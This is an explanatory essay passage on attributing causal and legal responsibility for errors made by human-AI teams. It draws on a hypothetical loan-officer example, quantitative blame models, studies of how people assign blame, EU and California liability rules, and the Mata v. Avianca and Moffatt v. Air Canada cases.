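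The probabilities describe the situation before the act, so bad luck does not raise the score. An investigator can also use the probabilities a party should have known. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its safety warning is still to blame, even if they believed it was safe.

People's own judgements can differ from each party's calculated share in an error. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), for example, participants blamed the developer most, although they thought that removing the AI would have made the most difference.

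Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply the idea to a whole working arrangement. They compare its error rate with that of a reference policy, such as a person working alone, and allow a discount if the arrangement saves time or money. The next table makes this comparison, without the discount, for the loan officer who resists only 12 of 60 wrong recommendations, giving the pair an error rate of 8.4%.

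| Reference policy | Its error rate | Blameworthiness of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 10% | 0 |
| AI alone | 8% | 0.004 |
| The same pair when she resisted 30 of 60 | 6.6% | 0.018 |

The pair makes the same 84 errors in every row, so the verdict depends on the choice of reference. A manager defending the purchase of the system would choose the officer alone, while an applicant's lawyer would prefer one of the other two. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule of taking the highest value would give 0.018, provided the bank could have kept the pair at its earlier standard without extra cost. The dispute would then be about which alternatives the bank actually had.

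Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's own test on essay marking shows how easy it is to use the wrong reference. They replaced one of two human markers with GPT-4 and measured how well the combined marks agreed with the correct ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The pair scored 0.478, so they reported a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This compares the human and GPT-4 with a perfect marker rather than with two human markers. If two human markers had scored 0.7, the blameworthiness relative to them would have been about 0.22.

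### Rules for a single error

A score of 0.004 means four extra errors in 1,000 applications, but it does not identify them. To determine who is responsible for a particular error, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin ask whether a person working alone would have made it too. They call the error inevitable if so and avoidable if not. They also ask whether the AI flagged the case, meaning that it passed the decision to a person.

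| | AI flagged the case | AI decided by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Inevitable error** | The person who decided | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
| **Avoidable error** | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin justify the rule for inevitable errors that the AI did not flag by arguing that an AI should always consider whether to ask for help. The rule rests on this standard of conduct and not on causation, because asking a person would have changed nothing. An AI system can't be held accountable, so in practice the supplier or the bank would bear its share.

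A test of the rules used a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays and a weak AI model that passed uncertain cases to a stronger model standing in for a doctor. The weak model flagged only two of the 85 cases that ended in inevitable errors. It decided the other 83 by itself, as well as all 73 cases that ended in avoidable errors. The rules therefore made the AI and the designer responsible for 156 of the 158 errors. The test did not include a person who saw wrong advice and followed it.

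That is the main risk when an AI advises and an officer decides. Every application then reaches her, so it is reasonable to treat them all as flagged. Of the pair's 66 errors, 30 are avoidable because she was right at first but accepted wrong advice. The other 36 count as inevitable. They include 20 shared errors and 16 in which she rejected correct advice. "Inevitable" is an odd word for those 16, since the AI had the correct answer, but the definition depends only on what the person would have done alone.

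If she then starts to accept more wrong advice and the pair makes 84 errors, 48 are avoidable and 36 are still inevitable. Her share falls from 55% to 43%, although all 18 extra errors come from her accepting advice she used to resist. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin do not discuss this case, but it follows from their definitions. They reason that the AI could have prevented an avoidable error by asking for help. That reasoning does not fit an officer who had the final say and accepted the wrong advice.

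In the payslip incident, the officer's first judgement was also wrong, but she based it on the AI's income figure. With only the payslip, she would probably have granted the loan, which makes the error avoidable, although her first judgement suggests it was inevitable and hers. "Working alone" therefore has to mean working without anything the AI supplied. A first judgement is evidence of how someone would decide alone only if the AI had no part in preparing the file.

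### Dividing one error among several parties

Judging each party separately can leave nobody to blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own restraint would have made almost no difference, and his degree of blameworthiness is close to 0. Yet together the fishermen could have saved the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the blameworthiness of the group, taking into account how hard it would have been to coordinate, and then divide it among the members.

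To divide it they use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the parties one at a time, notes how much each raises the total, and averages over every possible order. For two parties, A's share is

½[v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)],

where v is the blameworthiness of each group. This is the only method that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total, changing the parties' names must not change their shares, and a party that contributes more to every group must not receive a smaller share.

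*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the method to outcomes that involve chance. Here v(A) is the probability of the bad outcome if A acts as it did and everyone else does their best to prevent it. In the paper's example, two cars approach a snowy junction and collide because neither brakes. Braking would have failed 20% of the time for one car and 60% for the other. The car with the better chance of stopping receives a share of 0.64 and the other 0.24. Neither receives the remaining 0.12, because that is the chance of a crash even if both had braked.

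A calculated share can look more exact than it is. Suppose an error required both the AI's misreading and the officer's signature, and either party could certainly have prevented it. Each then receives exactly half the responsibility, because the method treats two necessary contributions as equal. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and cannot be divided among them. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that a party can receive more blame simply because it does more of the work.

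### How much the officer adds to the decisions

Other measures ignore fault and ask how much a person contributes to decisions in general. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of 0. They define the person's causal responsibility as

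H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

H(Z) is the entropy of the final decision, and H(Z | Y) is the entropy that remains once the automation's data, analysis and recommendation are known. A score of 0 means these fully determine the decision. A score of 1 means they provide no information about it, so Douer and Meyer treat the person as fully responsible.

Suppose the AI recommends granting and refusing equally often, and the officer departs from both kinds of recommendation at the same rate. She scores 0.47 if she departs from 10% of them and 0.08 if she departs from 1%. The next table applies the formula to several officers, considering only the AI's recommendation.

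| Officer | Departures per 1,000 | Score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrules the AI 46 times, 30 of them rightly | 46 | 0.27 | 66 |
| Overrules the AI 46 times at random | 46 | 0.27 | about 119 |
| Never looks at the AI's advice | 140 | 0.58 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | about 500 | 1 | about 500 |
| Reverses every recommendation | 1,000 | 0 | 920 |

The measure counts random departures from the AI's recommendation as a contribution, so the coin-tosser gets the highest possible score. The officer who reverses everything gets 0, because the AI's recommendation predicts her decision perfectly. The officer who never sees the AI's advice scores only 0.58, because she and the AI usually reach the same correct answer. These scores are inferences from the formula, which measures how well the AI's output predicts the decision, not what caused it. Douer and Meyer's main calculations assume a rational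 person who knows how accurate the system is.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports experiments in which 60 students judged whether rectangles came from a group of mostly long or mostly short ones, with help from an automatic classifier. Some students had a task on which they could be right only about 69% of the time alone. When their classifier was 87% accurate, the best use of it would have given them a responsibility score of 12%. Their measured score was 46%, but they would have done better by following the classifier, so most of their apparent contribution was harmful. In the other three combinations of people and classifiers, the measured score was within 13 percentage points of the score for the best use.

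The measure is more useful as a warning about how a system is set up. In Douer and Meyer's weapon-system example, if the person and the automation weigh mistakes the same way, the person's score falls below 20% once the automation is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects. A bank that relies on an officer's signature as a safeguard should be concerned if her score is 0.08, though it would still need to check whether she was missing errors or the AI was making hardly any.

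Entropy describes a series of decisions, so it can't give a score for one error. For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures. One is the person's share of the information behind the decision:

D(combined, system) / [D(combined, system) + D(combined, person)].

D is the distance between two probability estimates. "System" and "person" are the estimates from each source alone, and "combined" is the best estimate from both. The other measure is how reasonable the chosen action was, from 1 for the option with the highest expected value down towards 0 for worse ones.

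In one example, a system warns of a problem, but a person sees strong signs that nothing is wrong. The warning alone would put the chance of a problem at 72%, and her own observation alone would put it at 1%. Combining them gives 8%, much closer to her estimate, so her share of the information is 79%. She ignores the warning, but there is a problem. Given the payoffs in the example, ignoring the warning was worth 7.6 points on average and acting on it −8.4, so her choice scores 1, meaning it was fully reasonable, even though she contributed most of the information behind the error.

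The calculation needs well-founded probabilities, which a bank might have for missed payments but not for a promised pay rise. The reasonableness score also depends on the units of the payoffs. An option worth 0.24 points less than the best one scores about 0.79. If the bank expressed the same payoffs in units a hundred times smaller, the difference would be 24 and the score practically 0.

### When the partners have changed

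Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's rules compare the pair with a person working alone, so someone has to decide whether that person is the officer as she is now or as she was at the start. The next table uses the earlier examples of an officer who loses skill and one who comes to judge more like the AI. In both, the AI does not change and every application reaches the officer.

| Officer | Pair's errors | Her responsibility, judged by her current skill | Her responsibility, judged by her original skill |
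|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 66 | 36 | 36 |
| After losing skill | 81 | 66 | 36 |
| After coming to judge more like the AI | 71 | 56 | 26 |

The AI and the designer are responsible for the rest. After she loses skill, there are 30 applications that she can no longer get right alone. If the baseline is her current skill, errors on those applications count as inevitable, so she becomes responsible for them and the AI and designer's share falls from 30 errors to 15. If the baseline is her original skill, their share rises to 45. The last row is stranger, because this officer makes fewer errors alone than she did at the start, yet she is responsible for 20 more when the baseline is her current skill. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin do not consider a person whose skill changes, so these results are inferences from their rules. The choice of baseline would not matter for cases the AI decided by itself,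 because the AI and the designer are responsible for both kinds of error there.

Mu and Najib's method moves responsibility the other way. Suppose the AI skips a cross-check, the officer signs without reading the file, and an error follows. The cross-check alone would have cut the chance of the error to 20%. Reading the file alone would have cut it to 25%, because the officer catches three-quarters of the AI's errors when she works alone. If the two checks fail independently, her share is 0.45 and the AI's is 0.50. If her skill fades until she catches only 37.5% of the AI's errors, her share falls to about 0.23 and the AI's rises to 0.65, because she is less able to prevent the error.

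Both results have some justification. Judging her by what she can do now is fair if the bank's working arrangements wore down her skill, but it would also excuse an officer who had neglected her skill. Mu and Najib study how parties behave when they know what responsibility they will bear. An officer who knew that losing skill would halve her share would have one less reason to practise.

The entropy score has a different weakness, which Douer and Meyer acknowledge. It assumes that the person and the system behave stably, so it does not apply directly while people are learning or tiring. They recommend calculating it at different times and using periods when behaviour has settled. In their rectangle experiments, they treated the first 50 trials with each classifier as practice. For example, if the bank's officer departed from 10% of recommendations in the first half of the year and 1% in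 the second, the score for the whole year would be 0.31, which describes neither half. If the person and the system keep adapting, there may never be a settled period to use.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to mutual adaptation, because its method follows how two partners respond to each other within one case. In the paper's simulation, an AI recommended each treatment for a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a clinician could override it. In one failed case, overriding the AI at the tenth step would have given an 82% chance of success. About 54% of that effect came through the patient's condition, and the rest through what the clinician and the AI would have done next.

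The researchers used the Shapley value to divide the part of the effect that came through later decisions. They suggest that a clinician who had never worked with the current version of the AI might not be expected to predict its responses. She would then receive 73.5% of the blame for her action instead of all of it. An investigator could use this method to account for a recent update. In further simulations, as the clinician's trust in the AI increased, less of the effect passed through her later decisions and more through the AI's.

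The method still treats each partner's way of responding as fixed, so it does not model trust that grows from one patient to the next. Mu and Najib likewise assume that each party's choice depends only on the current situation. Even with fixed behaviour, records alone are not enough to determine what would have happened after a different choice, so Triantafyllou and colleagues had to add assumptions about how chance affects each step. They note that real cases often violate such assumptions.

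An investigator can look at what the officer could see instead of asking what she would have done alone. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) does this for AI agents. It labels an action a new error, a missed correction, an inherited consequence or a successful correction, using only the information available when the agent acted. An action is a missed correction only if the agent could see evidence of an existing mistake and had a permitted way to respond. In the payslip incident, the AI's misreading would be a new error and the officer's signature an inherited consequence. If the payslip had been on her screen, the signature would have been a missed correction, whether or not her skill had faded.

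*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that a checker who was never assigned a particular check should not be held responsible for an error just because she could have caught it. This condition would protect the officer from another unfair result. An investigator applying both tests would need the screen record and a list of the officer's duties, but no estimate of her skill. The labels do not produce percentages, and someone still has to judge what counts as visible in a long file.

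If the bank does want numbers, it should choose the reference before an error occurs. Its regular tests of the officer without the AI would let it calculate her responsibility twice, once from her original skill and once from her current skill. In the example of skill loss, the two results differ by the 30 errors that a year of working with the AI added to her own record. Neither calculation includes the manager who could have scheduled practice without the AI.

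## Who is blamed and who is liable

A party's calculated share in an error does not determine whom people will blame or who has to pay. Scholars have described two opposite dangers: that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an AI did, and that the nearest worker takes the blame for a failure that others could have prevented.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the first danger in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough to predict its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets these conditions, as does an operator who follows the manual. But a system that keeps learning changes its own behaviour in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Society must then either stop using such machines or accept that nobody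 can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

Mutual adaptation seems to widen the gap. In the payslip incident, the system had stopped displaying documents because the officer rarely opened them. No engineer decided to hide that payslip, and the officer did not know that her habits were changing what the system showed her. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a similar concern, a "responsibility cascade" in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the many steps of an AI agent's work.

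One reply is that people can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular event. The supplier could not have known which payslip would disappear, but it could have known that a system that hides unopened documents would eventually hide one that mattered. The supplier chose to release the system without testing for this, and the bank chose to install it. The reply is weaker when nobody had reason to test for that type of harm.

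Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that blaming someone who was in control is only one of several ways to hold people responsible, and that we can still use others, such as demanding an explanation. Maximilian Kiener has described almost the reverse of Matthias's problem, "responsibility abundance", in which so many parties could be responsible that it is hard to settle on any of them. Kiener's description fits the bank better, because the supplier, the head of lending and whoever approved the adaptive display all had some control, and each could blame the others.

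### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the second danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a crash, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control. Public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish also considered how automation had left them with less practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them at the hardest moment. A loan officer whose skill has faded after a year of good recommendations could be in a similar position, though with less at stake.

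One reasonable objection to this account is that the pilots did make serious errors, and an operator can deserve some blame even if the system's design made the error more likely. Another is that Elish's case studies show that workers can be blamed unfairly, but not how often this happens. Whether the blame is unfair depends on what the worker could see and do, so if the bank blames the officer who never saw the payslip, she is a moral crumple zone.

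The usual remedy for a responsibility gap is to name one human owner for each AI agent, but an owner with little power over the agent can become a crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they could do little to prevent. In September 2026, 72% of a panel of experts surveyed by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. One panellist, Amit Shah, said that calling an agent autonomous allowed "blame laundering with better vocabulary". SmarterArticles replies that naming an owner may only move the blame to the nearest employee.

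Both dangers can exist together, since Matthias asked who deserves blame and Elish asked who receives it. When nobody clearly deserves blame, people may still look for someone to blame, and the officer is easier to find than the engineer. Experiments can test whether people do this.

### Blame in a lending team

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 people recruited online. Participants read about a team of either two people or a person and an AI system that processed loan applications. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but the story did not reveal which member had caused it.

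Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two team members. A score of 100 meant the person in question was fully responsible, and 0 meant the teammate was. In some versions participants imagined being that person, and in others they judged someone else.

| Study and mistake | Person judged | Beside a human | Beside an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Discrimination | Oneself | 40.81 | 47.81 | 7.00 |
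| 2: Falsified finances | Someone else | 51.42 | 64.59 | 13.17 |
| 2: Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.83 | 64.96 | 11.13 |
| 3: Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 48.49 | 58.85 | 10.36 |
| 4: Discrimination | Someone else | 55.08 | 64.10 | 9.02 |
| 4: Discrimination | Oneself | 45.30 | 55.64 | 10.34 |

The paper's summary table gives 65.59 instead of 64.59 for the falsified finances, but the lower figure fits its other results. With either figure, participants assigned more responsibility to a person paired with an AI than to one paired with another human in every comparison. This was true for serious and minor mistakes, and even when participants had to take the extra responsibility themselves.

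In the first study, the average score of 47.81 means that people paired with an AI put slightly more than half the responsibility on the AI, even though they blamed themselves more than people with a human teammate did. Their answers also varied more, with a standard deviation of 33 points compared with 24 in the human-teammate group, so some must have put most of the responsibility on the AI and others most of it on themselves.

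Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy. People see an AI as bound by its instructions, so they see the human as the one who could have acted differently. In the second study, participants rated the human as much more autonomous than the AI. In a statistical analysis, this perception accounted for 5.33 points of the overall 12.15-point effect, or about 44%, so most of the effect has some other explanation.

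Even the 44% is uncertain, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Someone who had just blamed the human might describe the human as more autonomous to justify that answer. The researchers also tested whether people took more responsibility because they felt that AI threatened their worth or because they saw less of a mind in the AI, and found no support for either explanation.

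The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to a method and analysis beforehand. The effect appeared in all four studies, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, all four used imaginary lending teams, and the slider offered only two parties to blame. At a real bank, people could also blame the supplier, the manager who set the workload, or the bank itself.

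### When the AI is called an employee

A second set of results seems to point the other way. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied managers who have to approve AI-drafted work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to an experiment. Each manager had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five job descriptions or budget documents. The documents were the same in each group, but the researchers described their origin differently. They told one group that its members had used an AI tool to draft the documents, another that the author was "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that the author was Alex, a human employee. Afterwards, the managers divided 100 points of accountability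 for the documents among themselves, their team, their organisation's leaders, the AI system and anyone else. The final analysis covered 813 managers.

Across all the managers, the AI-employee label made no statistically significant difference to the main outcomes. It did make a difference among managers whose employers already had AI agents on their organisation charts. The next table shows the estimates for this group from the March 2026 draft.

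| Outcome | With the "AI tool" label | Change with the "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|
| Overall review score (F1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of errors found | 37% | −7 points |
| Share of flagged passages that were real errors | 70% | −8 points |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability they assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

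The main result is a fall of about 16% in the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of her flags that were correct. Both missed errors and false alarms lower it. Summaries of the experiment describe the result differently. Dunham's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026) covers the version published on 1 July and reports that error detection fell by about 16%. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* calls it a 16% reduction in "monitoring intensity", but the F1 score measures how well managers reviewed the documents, not how hard they tried. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors, which is close in relative terms to the March draft's fall of seven percentage points from 37%.

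A similar fall at the bank would raise the pair's errors from 66 to 72. The officer normally catches 30 of the AI's 80 errors. If she caught a fifth fewer because the bank had given the system a name and a job title, she would catch 24.

Dunham quotes Wiles as saying that managers who think of the AI as an employee are "kicking it down the road" when they ask someone else to review its work. The experiment partly supports a more favourable reading. Managers gained by asking for another reviewer if they had found fewer than half the errors and lost if they had found more. The typical manager found well under half, so asking was usually the right choice. Where organisations had AI agents on their charts, the employee label made managers' requests match their performance more often, by an estimated 17 percentage points. With that label, managers reviewed the documents less well but got help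 more often when they needed it. A bank would benefit from this only if the second reviewer checked the files properly.

Several features of the study call for caution:

- The affected group was small. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, only about 60 saw each label.
- The evidence on accountability is weaker than the evidence on review quality. The difference between organisations with and without AI agents on their charts was significant only at the 10% level for the managers' own share and for the AI's.
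- The researchers could randomise the label but not the organisation. Managers whose employers list AI agents may differ in ways the survey did not measure.

Wiles and colleagues checked whether heavy AI use, working in technology or firm size could explain the pattern, and concluded that none of them reproduced it. Their results for firm size are less clear, because in firms with up to 1,000 employees the employee label also moved about 5.5 points of accountability to the AI, although it did not affect the quality of the review. People may therefore start blaming the AI even if it has no place on the organisation chart.

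### Why the two studies differ

Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while the main result of Wiles and colleagues comes from comparing an AI employee with an AI tool. A person could feel more responsible when working with any AI than with a human colleague, but less responsible when the AI has a job title than when it doesn't.

Wiles and colleagues' third group allows a more direct comparison. In organisations without AI agents on their charts, managers took 3.8 points more accountability for an AI employee's documents than for a human employee's. That difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction as Nyilasy and colleagues' finding. In organisations with AI agents on their charts, managers took about six points less for the AI employee's documents. The studies' results therefore conflict mainly for workplaces where AI agents already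 have a formal place.

Perceived autonomy could explain this. If people hold the human responsible because the AI seems bound by its instructions, giving the AI a job description and a manager may make it seem freer and more responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect reverses when an AI is given broad authority. Wiles and colleagues did not measure how autonomous the AI seemed, so this explanation is untested.

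The participants also judged at different moments. In the lending stories, an investigation had found serious fault with the team, whereas the managers had just reviewed some documents and had not been told of any harm. A worker may feel less accountable while checking an AI employee's output and then receive most of the blame once a mistake comes to light. At the bank, this combination would be worse than either result alone, because the officer would check less carefully and still be blamed.

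Wiles recommends making a person responsible for each agent before anything goes wrong, and her co-author Matthew Kropp also told Fortune (2026) that some person has to be responsible. The experiment did not test whether naming a responsible person restores careful checking.

### What workers and mock jurors think

Surveys show little agreement about whom to blame. In a survey by the software company Asana, described in Startups Magazine, 20% of workers blamed the user of a failed AI agent, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator. Another 39% said that nobody was responsible or that they did not know. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) found a similar spread across several studies, with answers that included the chief technology officer, the supplier and the board. In October 2026, a study from the Wharton business school also found opinion split. *Who's to Blame if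 AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that managers found it unclear who should be held responsible as companies give AI systems more autonomy.

These answers depend on how the question is asked. Survey respondents asked about AI agents in general can say "I don't know", while participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' study had to place a slider between two parties. The surveys are better evidence that organisations have not decided who is responsible than that workers escape blame in practice.

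In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge, as jurors would, a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions of the case, an AI had also examined the scan. About 73% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the brain bleed that the radiologist missed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

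The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but it looked less excusable when the AI had given the correct answer. This is partly reasonable, because a warning is a reason to look again. But a warning is a weaker reason if the AI flags many healthy scans, and jurors can't take this into account unless someone tells them how often it does.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had received an AI's advice on a drug dose. A doctor who accepted advice to give the standard treatment was safer from liability than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection.

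Judgements like these give professionals a reason to follow an AI even when they doubt it. Suppose the bank's managers, like the mock jurors, judged the officer most harshly when she overruled a correct recommendation. She does so in 16 applications, and she could avoid that blame by never overruling the AI. The pair's errors would then rise from 66 to the AI's 80. A bank that wants her independent judgement has to review the errors she accepted as closely as the correct advice she rejected, and give her credit for the 30 errors she catches.

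### Who pays under the new EU rules

One practical answer to the responsibility gap is a law that makes a company pay without a finding that anyone there behaved badly. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes this approach. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It mainly holds the manufacturer liable, which for an AI system usually means the developer or supplier. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim against the importer or, failing that, certain other companies in the supply chain. An organisation that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A hospital that retrained a scan-reading system on its own doctors' decisions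 could be liable in this way if the change was large enough.

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product.

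Proving a defect in an AI system can be very difficult for a patient, so the Directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. The records described earlier could therefore decide a case, because a company with no usable logs would find it harder to show that its system had worked properly.

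Two provisions are directly relevant to joint work. First, a manufacturer that keeps control of a product through updates can be liable for defects that an update introduces, even if the original version was sound. Second, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced because somebody else also contributed to the damage. If a defective system misses a brain bleed and a radiologist carelessly agrees, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

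The refused loan applicant, however, would get no compensation under this Directive. It covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination alone.

An applicant in the EU would need another legal basis, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Recording a monthly salary as an annual one could breach that duty. The applicant would have to prove the breach and show that it caused actual damage, such as the extra cost of a loan elsewhere. The claim would mainly be against the bank, because it decides why and how it uses the data. The bank would avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible, and it could not normally do so by blaming the officer, because she acted on its behalf.

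The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence by AI developers and users easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims based on fault still depend largely on each country's law.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

California has dealt with the responsibility gap through a law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a suit over the payslip, neither the supplier nor the bank could argue that the system had acted by itself.

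The law does not create a new right to compensation or make anyone automatically liable. The person suing still has to prove everything an ordinary claim requires, which for negligence is a duty of care, a failure to meet it, damage, and a causal link. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or deny having caused it.

A defendant can still argue that another person was at fault, so AB 316 does much less to address the moral crumple zone than the responsibility gap. The supplier could not blame its AI's autonomy, but it could say that the officer should have checked the income figure. The officer's defence would depend on evidence that the payslip was not on her screen.

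SmarterArticles describes a Harvard group's proposal to distinguish between AI agents, much as medieval English law distinguished between dogs, foxes and wolves. Whoever actually controls the agent would be liable. This would address the crumple zone more directly, but a court would have to decide who had control, which is often disputed in joint work.

### Two decided cases

Courts have already judged professionals who relied on AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. Another lawyer at the firm, Peter LoDuca, did not check that the decisions existed before signing the document that cited them. When the airline's lawyers and the court could not find the decisions, the two men at first stood by them.

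In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. The court had to find that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and it based this finding partly on their conduct after others questioned the citations. It did not have to determine how ChatGPT produced the citations or whether the client had lost money, because the fine was meant to punish misconduct, not to compensate anyone.

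LoDuca and the loan officer each signed something that contained an AI's mistake, but LoDuca could have looked up the decisions in minutes, whereas the loan officer's screen did not show the payslip. *Mata* is therefore a poor precedent for blaming everyone who signs, though it does show that an AI's fabrication does not excuse a professional who had the means and the duty to check.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal rejected what it understood as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about 650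 Canadian dollars in damages.

Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's information was wrong, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. He did not have to identify an employee who had made a mistake. The ruling does not bind other courts, but the same reasoning would make it hard for a bank to avoid responsibility for a wrong answer by blaming its software.

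| Rule or case | Whom it reaches | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, and sometimes an importer, another supplier or a company that substantially modified the product | Defect, covered damage and a causal link, with presumptions that can help the claimant |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Mainly the organisation that decides how to use the data | Breach, damage and a causal link |
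| California's AB 316 | Anyone sued who developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever the underlying claim requires |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | The lawyers and their firm | Bad faith in submitting and defending false citations |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The company that used the chatbot | Duty of care, careless misinformation, reasonable reliance and loss |

None of these rules requires a percentage of causal responsibility before the injured person can recover anything. Percentages may matter afterwards, when a supplier and a bank dispute how to divide the cost. The two companies can settle much of that in advance by contract, including who pays for errors that began after the system adapted to the bank's staff.
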